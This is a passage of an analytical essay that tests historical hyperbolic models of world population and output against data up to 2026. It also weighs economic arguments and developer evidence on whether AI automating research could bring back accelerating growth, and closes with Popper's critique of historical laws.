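When N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential, but when N is large, the second term dominates and the curve goes to infinity. For the years up to 1700, the best fit gives T as 2,800 years, C as 1,090 billion person-years and a singularity date of 3130. For 1700 to 2000, C is 263 billion and the singularity date is 2030. The pace of growth quadrupled in about 1693, where the two curves meet, so the older data do not point to a singularity in the twenty-first century.

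Yakovenko finds that population grew exponentially between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, which supports the view that history moved in steps. But this result has the same weakness as every other study of the period. For the years before 1 CE, *Anthropogenic land-use estimates for the Holocene; HYDE 3.2* gives one figure per thousand years, so only about eight figures cover those 7,000 years. These figures also come largely from McEvedy and Jones, who thought that early population growth was exponential, so Yakovenko's result may just reflect their assumption.

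The break around 1700 is better supported, although its exact date is uncertain. What We Owe the Future dates the sharp upturn in HYDE to about 1750. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, but Garfinkel points out that coal mattered little to growth before the nineteenth century.

### What a thousandfold rise can settle

Defenders of the curves reply that errors of this size hardly matter compared with the growth the curves are meant to explain. Population has risen from perhaps 4 million to 8 billion, a 2,000-fold increase, or about eleven doublings. If the first figure is wrong by a factor of two, the true number is ten or twelve doublings.

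Growth certainly accelerated at some point, as this reply says. If population had grown at one constant rate from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 8 billion in 2020, it would have been 5.8 billion in 1500, more than ten times the highest published estimate. No plausible error in the ancient figures could explain a difference that large. The reply also shows that mistakes about the ancient economy don't undermine Roodman's explosion date, provided that his equation is right.

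Claims about growth before 1500, which distinguish a single accelerating curve from a late jump, remain sensitive to the choice of population estimates. They depend on comparing two very slow growth rates, and replacing McEvedy and Jones's population estimate for the year 1 with Biraben's reverses which rate is higher.

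## What population and output did after 1970, and how the predicted dates fared

The figures for the ancient world are poor, but those since 1950 are good and also make a fairer test. Von Foerster and his colleagues had estimates up to 1958, and Korotayev and Malkov fitted their output curve to data up to 1973, so nobody could have adjusted either curve to fit later data.

### Population against the curve

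*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which world population passed each billion. The next table compares those years, and United Nations figures for 2020 and 2024, with two versions of the hyperbola: the 1960 equation with its original constants, and the simplified form, 215,000/(2027 − t).

| Year | Population (billions) | Equation of 1960 | Simplified hyperbola |
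|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| 2024 | 8.2 | 63 | 72 |

The simplified curve matched world population almost exactly in 1974. For 1990 it gave 5.8 billion people, about half a billion too many, and for 2000 it gave 8.0 billion, a total the world reached only in the early 2020s. Its values for later years are far too high.

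The 1960 paper's margin of error for the singularity date, five and a half years either way, is too small to account for the equation's overestimate. With the date moved to the end of that range, in 2032, and the other constants unchanged, the equation still gives about 22 billion people for 2024.

### Why the break has several dates

Korotayev dates population's departure from the hyperbola to the early 1970s. Press reports in 2026 put it around 1993, a date that UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) attributes to the historian Alan MacEachern. Both dates are defensible, because the growth rate began to fall long before total population fell behind the original curve.

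| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on the 1960 curve | Singularity date from this period alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–1960 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2026 |
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2016 |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2039 |
| 1987–1999 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2059 |
| 1999–2024 | 1.3% | 9.4% | 2092 |

In the 1960s population grew faster than the equation predicted, and by 1974 it was almost half a billion above the predicted figure. Growth then fell below the predicted rate, but population stayed above the equation's figure until about 1993. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation's figures for the 1970s and 1980s were more accurate than many demographers' projections. The simplified curve starts from a higher level, so population was not ahead of it when growth slowed, and the break shows up in the 1970s.

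The last column comes from drawing a hyperbola through the two ends of each period. If the population is N₁ in year t₁ and N₂ in year t₂, the curve through both points has

t* = (N₂t₂ − N₁t₁)/(N₂ − N₁)

For 2 billion people in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960, this gives (3 × 1960 − 2 × 1927) / (3 − 2) = 2026. On a true hyperbola, every row would give the same date, apart from a few years' rounding error. Since the 1970s, the date has instead moved later by more than one year for each year that passed. This is better evidence against the law than a single predicted date passing uneventfully.

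### The day itself, and the projections now

World population was about 8.3 billion in 2026, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), and women now have about 2.2 children each, down from four in the mid-1970s. GlobeChart's *World Population & Demographics*, an unofficial compilation, puts current growth at 0.84 per cent a year, or about 70 million people.

The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and to be 10.2 billion in 2100, 700 million fewer than it expected for 2100 a decade earlier. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent probability of a peak this century, up from about 30 per cent ten years before. That edition was still the current one on the Division's website in October 2026.

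Newspapers covered 13 November with both amusement and corrections. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quoted the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen on the birthday joke and the prediction's margin of error. Some reports wrongly called the model exponential. A few days before the date, Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objected to judging the paper as a literal forecast, because von Foerster expected some control on population to develop.

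Rocha has a point, because the paper's warning was conditional and the condition changed. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and average family size is close to what the three researchers asked for, though no "peoplo-stat" brought this about. But that argument does not defend the equation, which contains nothing that anyone could have used to predict when birth rates would fall.

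### Two re-analyses from 2025

Yakovenko, who found hyperbolic growth only after about 1700, with a singularity date of 2030, also proposed a way for population to avoid the infinity. He borrowed it from quantum physics, where two curves that seem about to cross bend away from each other. Applied to population it gives

N = C/√[(t* − t)² + τ²]

where τ is 32 years. Long before t* the second term is negligible and the curve is hyperbolic. At t* the first term vanishes and population reaches its maximum, C/τ. Kapitza had put a similar term into the yearly gain, so his population levels off. Yakovenko puts it into population itself, which therefore peaks and falls. With his constants the peak is 8.23 billion in 2030, and by 2062 only 5.82 billion people remain.

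On a hyperbola, the characteristic time of growth equals the number of years left before the singularity date, t*, so it shrinks as that date approaches. He argues that the turn comes because this time cannot become much shorter than a human life. In his formula it never falls below 2τ, or 64 years.

That may explain why growth stopped accelerating, but the steep fall afterwards comes from the algebra. Squaring t* − t makes the curve symmetrical, so population in 2062 must equal population in 1998. Deaths would have to exceed births by an average of about 75 million a year for 32 years, yet the formula doesn't include births, deaths or ages. The peak already looks too low. Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's, but the UN total has now passed 8.23 billion. His curve also implies growth of about 0.4 per cent in 2026, around half the rate that GlobeChart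 gives. He allows that the decline might come a decade or two later without affecting his main findings, so the 2030 date is approximate.

Yakovenko also found that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000, by 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. He takes this as support for his view that fossil fuels drove the hyperbolic growth. But two quantities that both rise steeply over the same three centuries will usually look proportional. After 2000, carbon dioxide kept climbing while population growth slowed, so the two no longer rose in step.

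Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, looked at the growth rate directly. They assembled 206 population figures since 10,000 BCE, smoothed them, calculated the percentage growth rate at each point and plotted one divided by that rate against time. On a hyperbola these values fall in a straight line and reach zero at t*. From about 1680 to 1966 they did roughly that, heading for 2026, although disturbances continued until about 1790. After 1966 the line turned upwards, and population since then has followed

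N proportional to (t − 1919)^1.1

This is close to growth by a constant number of people each year. The method shows a change in growth when it happens, before the total drifts off a curve. Its weakness is the smoothing, which matters little for 1966 but a lot for the ancient periods in which Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also see hyperbolic growth.

The new curve has no peak. Scaled to 8.2 billion people in 2024, it reaches about 13.6 billion in 2085 and nearly 15 billion in 2100. Yakovenko's formula gives a little over 4 billion for 2085, and the UN projects about 10.3 billion. The two formulas both fit the last sixty years fairly well, yet their results for 2085 differ by a factor of about three. The UN's demographers build their projection from births and deaths at each age, country by country. They have had to revise it too, but most of the people who will be parents in the 2040s are already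 alive, and only a method of this kind uses that fact.

### Output and research since 1950

Korotayev and Malkov's quadratic hyperbola for GWP reaches infinity in 2005. The growth rate it predicts is 2 divided by the number of years left until 2005, so we can compare it with actual growth decade by decade. The actual rates from 1960 onwards are rounded.

| Decade | Actual growth of world output per year | Growth on the curve |
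|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| 1960–1970 | about 5% | 5.1% |
| 1970–1980 | about 4% | 6.8% |
| 1980–1990 | about 3% | 10% |
| 1990–2000 | about 3% | 23% |

The curve fits the last two decades of its data but stops fitting immediately afterwards. World output grew about 4 per cent a year in the 2000s and 3.5 per cent in the 2010s, and its growth has stayed near 3 per cent since the recovery from the pandemic.

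Output thus stopped accelerating at about the same time as population, as Korotayev says. Population growth has since fallen by more than half and is still falling, whereas output growth dropped once and then stayed within a narrow band. Output's path since the drop looks more like ordinary exponential growth than the upper half of a logistic curve. More than half of the drop in output growth reflects slower population growth. Growth in output per person fell from about 3 per cent a year in the 1960s to a little over 2 per cent in the 2010s.

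Even that modest slowdown is a problem for the simplest form of the feedback. In Kremer's simple model, technology should now improve more than twice as fast as in 1970, because there are more than twice as many people, but the output figures show no sign of this. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, whose estimates Roodman reworked, found that research productivity in the United States had halved about every 13 years, and that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers rose fast enough to keep growth steady, but not to speed it up.

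None of this proves that output can accelerate only when population does. Johansen and Sornette worked through a model with a fixed population, in which technology A and capital K feed each other:

dA/dt = b × A^φ × K^β

dK/dt = a × A^(1−α) × K^α

Here a and b are constants, φ has the same meaning as in Kremer's model, β measures how strongly extra capital speeds up research, and α is capital's share in production. Both quantities reach infinity at a finite date if φ + β is greater than 1, even if neither would do so alone. But with φ at about −2, the value Roodman derived from the American data, β would have to exceed 3. Doubling the capital used in research would then speed up invention more than eightfold, which is far more than doubling buildings and laboratory equipment has ever done.

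### Where 2052 comes from

Johansen and Sornette are physicists who also study stock-market crashes, and they treated population as a bubble of the same kind. They began with a power law,

N = A + B(t* − t)^z

where A and B are now just fitted constants. Fitted to UN figures for the years 0 to 1998, it gave a singularity date of 2078, with z at −1.9. They did not trust this date, because quite different dates fitted almost equally well. So they added a wave to the curve, by multiplying the power law by a term containing

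cos[ω ln(t* − t) + φ₀]

where ω (omega) sets the frequency and φ₀ the starting point. The wave is regular in the logarithm of the time remaining, so its cycles get shorter as t* approaches. In the fits each cycle was about 2.8 times shorter than the one before. Such log-periodic waves, as they are called, appear in materials close to breaking, and Johansen and Sornette had reported them before several market crashes.

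Adding the wave cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the best date to 2056. They then repeated the fit seven times, leaving out up to three points at either end or adding the figure for 1999. Seven of the eight fits gave dates within ten years of 2052. The exception used only data up to 1970, so the method would not have produced this date thirty years earlier.

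The narrow range is weaker evidence than it appears. The formula has seven adjustable constants, and only three of the data points are from before 1500. The period from the year 0 to 1998 contains only about three and a half cycles. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that the historical population figures themselves come from statistical models. They also say that output leads to the same date, but they did not estimate a date for GWP. Instead, they tried 2040, 2050 and 2060 and found that the data looked reasonable with each. The best independent support is a fit to the Dow Jones index of American shares since 1790, which gave 2053, but only after they had discarded most of the solutions because the constants looked implausible.

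That last fit led to a forecast that the Dow Jones would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. The gap is much wider for population. With an exponent of about −1.35, the average in these fits, the curve implies population growth of roughly 5 per cent a year in 2026, about six times the actual rate.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had slowed since a peak they dated to 1970. They replied that real systems never reach a mathematical infinity, because friction and limited size curb growth first. They argued that humanity had entered the transition to a new regime about 80 years early, which is only 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied. The futures they considered possible included severe recession, a society that values knowledge above goods, and a new burst of growth in space. Because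 they allowed so many outcomes and treated an error of 80 years either way as small, it is hard to think of any twenty-first-century events that would have contradicted their prediction.

### The dates compared

| Date | Who | Quantity and method | State of the test in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Grinchenko | Stages of evolution | Published twenty years after the date, so never a forecast |
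| 2004 | Panov | Spacing of his milestones | Passed without runaway change |
| 2005 | Korotayev and Malkov | GWP to 1973, quadratic hyperbola | Passed; growth had fallen below the curve in the 1970s |
| 2026 | Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population to 1958, hyperbola | Passed; 8.3 billion people |
| 2027 | Korotayev | Panov's milestones, power law for their rate | Open; depends on what counts as a milestone |
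| 2029 | Korotayev | Modis's milestones, same method | Open; the expected milestones are mostly missing |
| 2030 | Yakovenko | Population since 1700, hyperbola with a peak | Open; population is already above the predicted peak |
| 2047 | Roodman | GWP since 10,000 BCE, growth with random shocks | Open; growth is well below the fitted rate |
| 2052 ± 10 | Johansen and Sornette | Population since the year 0, power law with waves | Open; population growth is far below the curve |

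Each curve also describes the years before its singularity, so we can partly test the dates that have not yet passed. In the fit to Modis's list, the gap after each milestone is the time remaining until the singularity divided by 2.054. Starting from the Internet in 1995, this puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. By now there should have been four events as important as the discovery of DNA's structure or the spread of the Internet. Modis has added only one, artificial intelligence, but someone else could find three more, so the milestone dates are the hardest in the table to test.

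Roodman's date is easier to check against new data. With B at 0.55, an explosion in 2047 implies output growth of nearly 9 per cent a year in 2026 and 15 per cent in 2035. The model's random shocks could explain slower growth for some years. But if world output is still growing by about 3 per cent a year in the mid-2030s, refitting the model to the longer series will almost certainly move the date later again.

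## Whether AI can take the place of people in the feedback

World output stopped accelerating at about the time population growth began to slow. One explanation is that when most people were poor, more output led to more people, and so to more inventors. As people grew richer they had fewer children, and more output no longer led to more people. If so, machines able to do research could restore the feedback and allow much faster growth, because a growing economy can build more machines even if people don't have more children.

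### How the loop broke

Tom Davidson, then Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, gave the argument its best-known form in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He asked whether economics rules out explosive growth, defined as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, before 2100.

His answer depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that more output leads to more of them. Capital always is, because people reinvest part of what they produce. Labour was accumulable too while extra food allowed more children to survive, and more people had more ideas. Doubling all these inputs more than doubled output, so growth accelerated. In rich countries, birth rates began to fall around 1880 even though incomes kept rising, so more output no longer led to more labour. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily, by about 2 per cent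 a year.

Acceleration may instead have ended because ideas became much harder to find, in which case a new supply of researchers would help less. Davidson thinks falling birth rates mattered more. In the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still grown in response to rising output, even with ideas getting harder to find as fast as they did. His inference is reasonable, but it relies on the models whose reliability is in question, and there is only one such break in history to test them on.

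Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10 per cent in his main text, and at about 30 per cent in an appendix. Without advanced AI, he expected growth to slow because the number of researchers would grow more slowly. The experts in a survey he cites were far more doubtful, and all were at least 90 per cent sure that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average up to 2100. But Davidson had the impression that they did not specialise in such long-range forecasts, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. The survey had also reminded them of twentieth-century growth but not of the longer acceleration.

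### People and machines in the same equation

Kremer's general research equation, dA/dt = g × N^ψ × A^φ, shows what changes when machines replace people. As before, A is technology, N is population, and ψ measures the benefit of having more researchers. The lower φ is, the more quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose population grows at a steady rate regardless of output. With ψ at 1 and φ at −2, roughly the value Roodman derived from American data, technology grows only a third as fast as population. When population stops growing, technological growth slows towards zero.

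Now suppose that machines can do every job, including research, and let M be their number. Three equations describe the economy:

Y = A × M^α

dM/dt = sY

dA/dt = g × M^ψ × A^φ

Output Y depends on technology and machines, with α below 1 because land and other natural resources are fixed. The economy spends a share s of its output on new machines, and wear and tear is left out for simplicity. Dividing the second equation by M shows that the number of machines grows at the rate sA × M^(α−1). This rate rises if technology grows more than 1−α times as fast as the number of machines. The growth rate of technology rises in turn if ψ times the growth rate of machines exceeds 1−φ times that of technology. Both can happen together only if

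ψ > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

Growth is then superexponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. Kremer's model has the same condition, because investment in machines takes the place of births in the feedback. With ψ = 1 and φ = −2, the condition holds if α is above two thirds.

A more realistic case is that people keep some of the work. Let f be the share of tasks that machines do, in production and research alike, with the number of people fixed and land left out. If ordinary capital earns 40 per cent of income and labour 60 per cent, α becomes 0.4 + 0.6f, and the effect of machines on research shrinks from ψ to ψf. The condition becomes

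ψf > 0.6(1 − f)(1 − φ)

At the same values of ψ and φ, machines would have to do about 64 per cent of all tasks. If φ were 0, 38 per cent would be enough.

The effect also depends on which tasks machines take over. If they take over all research but no production, the condition is ψ > 0.6(1−φ), which fails when φ is −2. If they take over all production but no research, output is proportional to the number of machines, and growth speeds up whenever human researchers improve technology. In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, while automating research alone might not. An AI that only does research could therefore transform its field without making world output accelerate again.

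Davidson has since developed the argument with three economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides research into connected sectors, such as software, computer chips and everything else. Better chips and software make AI workers cheaper, so the same spending buys more of them, an effect that the three equations above leave out. Diminishing returns have also been much weaker in chip research than in research elsewhere. Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that growth becomes explosive once machines do 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector, and that automating 8 per cent doubles the long-run growth rate. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

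The figure is 13 or 64 per cent, depending on the returns to research assumed for a few industries. The lower figure is based on the assumption that research on chips and software will keep yielding the returns it has so far.

### What the old curves add

The long-run record gives the argument some support. Population and output grew faster as they became larger, at least over the last few centuries before 1960, and the acceleration ended after people stopped turning extra income into extra children. One would expect both if growth accelerates because extra output can be used to expand the workforce.

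But the constants in the historical curves reflect how quickly families turned food into adult workers and how often those workers had useful ideas. For machines, the corresponding numbers depend on the price of chips, the supply of electricity and the kinds of research that software can do, none of which affected growth in the year 1000 or 1800. Roodman's median date of 2047 therefore does not estimate when machines might take the place of people in the feedback, and neither do the dates of 2027–2029 that Akaev and his co-authors connect with human-level AI.

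Davidson accepts this limit. He does not rely on the long-run models to predict future growth unless AI can replace human workers, and he takes the probability of that from separate AI forecasts.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Suppose a research project has ten tasks that each take a month and must be done in sequence. If machines do nine of them instantly, the project takes one month instead of ten. Better machines cannot shorten it further, because the remaining month is human work. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) names three things that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks slow the whole process.

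Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the 13 per cent threshold depends on assuming that this problem does not arise. In their basic model, enough work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti object that if tasks depend on one another more closely, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and the acceleration trails off. Davidson and colleagues reply that it can continue if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. That may be right, but the argument then depends on how fast machines take over tasks rather than how many they do, and nobody has shown that the pace will be sufficient.

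Past automation is also a reason for caution, because growth in the leading economies did not accelerate when machines took over most farm work and much factory work. One reason is that people moved to tasks that had not existed before. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist Nordhaus describes a race between automating old tasks and inventing new ones. He thinks automation could outpace the invention of new tasks if machines also took over the work of automating. Even then, some jobs might stay human, since people may want a human carer, for example, however capable the machines are.

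### Experiments, materials and time

The condition for superexponential growth already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, through φ, so that difficulty alone does not refute the argument. But researchers also need time and physical resources. A drug trial takes years, and a new chip factory needs land, power and specialised equipment.

AI research has the same problem with computing power. OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments, according to an estimate in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Two of the co-authors had earlier tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

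Higher output can pay for more chips, but this loop is slower than one that runs through software alone. Forethought, a research organisation, gives odds of about 50 per cent that feedback through software could by itself sustain accelerating AI progress, about 65 per cent for feedback through chip technology, and 80 per cent for chip production. These odds are judgements about AI progress, not world output.

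Physical work would need robots as well. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, apply a population equation to humanoid robots to work out when their growth could become self-sustaining. In the simplest case, each robot must help to make more than one successor before it wears out. Today people organise the manufacture of robots, and by a rough estimate there were only 10,000 humanoids in 2025. The paper therefore treats self-sustaining production as hypothetical and does not forecast it.

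Davidson answers such objections partly by pointing out that some businesses grow by 30 per cent a year and that biological populations can grow faster. These examples show that parts of a system can grow quickly while the rest supplies what they need. They are weaker evidence about a whole economy, which has no larger economy to supply it. Davidson thought it less than 50 per cent likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30 per cent a year, but admitted having spent very little time on the question.

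### Nordhaus's tests

If such an acceleration were approaching, it should leave traces in economic statistics. Nordhaus looked for them with a model in which an economy combines labour with "information capital", such as computers and software, that improves at a fixed rate h. What matters is how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make no difference to growth. If it is above 1, information capital makes up more and more of the economy until output is roughly proportional to it. The growth rate of output then approaches

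growth rate = h + b × e^(ht)

where b is a constant and t is time. This growth is superexponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date, so by "Singularity" Nordhaus means growth above 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, with information capital improving by 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth becomes enormous after about 70 years.

He applied six tests to American data:

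| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Highest in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Capital fell slowly relative to output | Negative |
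| Information capital a growing share of all capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computing showing up in other industries | No broad rise in their productivity growth | Negative |

Even the two positive results point to a distant date. In the simulation, rapid growth begins when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the recent pace, capital would reach that share around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share. The rise in capital's share may also have other causes, such as housing or measurement errors.

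Nordhaus published a later version in 2021 with seven tests. According to Davidson, five of them counted against an approaching acceleration, and the other two suggested one around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040 but not later in the century. The data end in about 2014, before the current kind of AI existed, so the tests show that ordinary computing had not changed the path of the economy, but they cannot show how machines that can do research would affect it.

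### Feedback within AI research

More recent evidence concerns AI research itself, where developers already use AI to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or more computing power. They follow a small improvement around the loop:

1. Algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, so developers need less computing power to reach a given level of performance.
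2. The next AI model scores about 0.065 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale.
3. The better model makes AI research more productive, by x per cent for each point on the index.
4. Each 1 per cent of extra research effort eventually makes algorithms another 1 per cent more efficient.

The improvement at the end of the loop is therefore 0.065x per cent. Progress accelerates by itself only if this exceeds the original 1 per cent, which requires x to be above about 15.

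To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compared two models from Anthropic, an AI developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate such gains. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point.

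Other inputs would change the conclusion. The threshold of 15 assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that it rises tenfold. With that estimate and no other change, the threshold falls to about 7, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort has probably been growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, so its current value is higher if most of the gain came with the newest models. Two of the co-authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

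In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim of a long period of accelerating machine intelligence is extraordinary and needs strong evidence. He cites bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and adds that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance. On the capabilities index too, each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points. But by the same calculation as before, linear gains on the index can still sustain the loop if each point makes research sufficiently more productive.

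### What developers report

Developers' own figures show that AI now does much of the work in their laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its engineers first wrote all the code themselves, then asked chatbots for short pieces, and then used agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement, Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its coding agent. Code output per person has risen eightfold. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly 600 dollars in late August.

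None of these figures measures discoveries. Spending is an input to research. Code output rose eightfold, but Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain only half that large. AI may write long programs where a person would have written short ones, or code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. If choosing good experiments is the slow part of research, even a company whose AI writes all its code may not progress much faster.

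More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which compared its models' choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that its models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and one from April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. This suggests AI can help with judgement as well as routine work, though Anthropic was testing its own models.

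Cunningham and his co-authors also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Its progress could therefore accelerate in those fields while work harder to check, and most of the economy, changed much more slowly.

So far, AI has had little visible effect on output. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by a total of 0.8 per cent over the next three. Meanwhile, the revenue of AI companies has roughly tripled each year. These findings are compatible because a small industry hardly affects total output. If an industry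 makes up 0.1 per cent of world output, tripling it adds only 0.2 percentage points to world growth. After five such years, however, it would be about a quarter the size of the original world economy, and its effect would be obvious in national accounts.

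## Whether one world history can support a law

The argument that machines could restore the feedback assumes that the feedback caused the past acceleration and would do so again under similar conditions. The philosopher Karl Popper questioned this kind of assumption in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), arguing that nobody can infer a law of development from a single historical process or predict a future that depends on discoveries not yet made.

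### Laws and trends

A law, in Popper's sense, is a claim that a particular result follows whenever particular conditions hold. A trend is the direction something took in one place and period. It is a law that copper expands as it gets hotter, and physicists can test it on any piece of copper. The claim that world population grew faster and faster between 1500 and 1960 describes a trend. Historians can check whether the claim is true, but even if it is, it implies nothing about growth in 1961.

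Popper compared the search for a law of human development to watching one caterpillar. However closely people observed it, they could not foresee the butterfly unless they had seen other caterpillars change. He also used population growth as an example of a trend, and warned that a trend that had lasted hundreds or even thousands of years could change within a decade. World population growth peaked in the early 1960s, a few years after his book came out.

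Popper did accept that scientists can explain trends. A trend lasts as long as the conditions behind it last, and the mistake is to project it forward without asking what those conditions are. Reading von Foerster's equation as a law makes this mistake, because the equation contains only the number of people and the date. The objection applies less to Kremer's derivation, which assumes that extra income produces more surviving children. Researchers can check that assumption in any country, and the curve should fail where it stops being true. The objection applies most to the milestone fits, because the mechanism Korotayev proposes for them requires inventors, who did not exist for most of the four billion years in question.

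### Predicting discoveries

Popper's argument about the future has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Defenders of the population–technology feedback can hardly dispute the first premise, because their models depend on it. The second premise is clearly true of the content of discoveries, since anyone who could describe a future theory in full would already have it, but it is less convincing for their pace. Kremer's model gives a rate of technological progress without specifying any invention, much as an insurer can estimate next year's deaths without knowing who will die.

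The insurer's method works only while the causes of death stay much the same, and growth models likewise work only while inventions keep having the same kind of effect. In Kremer's model, every improvement in technology allows more people to live. The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, the year of von Foerster's article, instead helped lower birth rates. Birth rates in rich countries had begun to fall long before, so the pill explains only part of the decline, but it shows that what people invent can matter as much as how fast they invent it. This is a bigger problem for predictions of a technological singularity, which depend on one particular kind of invention.

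Popper didn't think his argument ruled out all social science. Researchers could still test a theory by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. Turchin's distinction between forecasts and scientific predictions relies on the same point.

### Many states and one world

Researchers in cliodynamics test rival models against evidence not used to build them. When that evidence is about the past, they call the test retrodiction. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) consider it the main way to test theories of history and point out that geologists, astrophysicists and evolutionary biologists use it too.

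Turchin and Korotayev apply this standard to structural-demographic theory, Goldstone's account of why states break down. Goldstone developed it from a detailed study of the English Civil War, so they admit that the first tests were partly circular. Later researchers brought new data, and Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that they and others have studied, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. A simpler, Malthusian theory blames upheaval on falling living standards alone. Turchin and Korotayev say it cannot explain the beginning or the end of Russia's Time of Troubles in the early seventeenth century. They also find that, as Goldstone's theory implies, better living standards do not end the unrest while too many people are still competing for elite positions.

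The evidence is weaker than twenty independent successes would be. Four of the crises occurred in the seventeenth century, in England, Russia, China and the Ottoman Empire, and a common cause such as the cold climate of the time may have contributed to all of them. The list also consists almost entirely of crises, and judging how well the theory works requires knowing how often pressure built up without a breakdown. Some of the research does cover calmer periods, including a study of why Britain avoided revolution after 1832.

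With data on many societies, researchers can also test which changes came first. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Big Gods and big science*, describe a method called dynamic regression. In a simplified form, for each society,

complexity at time t+1 = a + b × (complexity at t) + c × (warfare at t)

Here a, b and c are constants estimated from all the societies together. If c is clearly above zero, earlier warfare helps to predict later complexity, even after allowing for how complex the society already was. Researchers can then replace warfare with farming or religion and see which version predicts best. An unmeasured cause that affects both warfare and complexity can still produce a misleading result, and neighbouring societies are not fully independent because they copy one another. But researchers can at least compare societies that had intense warfare with societies that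 did not.

Population, technology and output all rose together over world history, and there is no second world for comparison in which population grew while technology stood still. Kremer's five isolated regions come closest to providing one, but they are too few to settle much.

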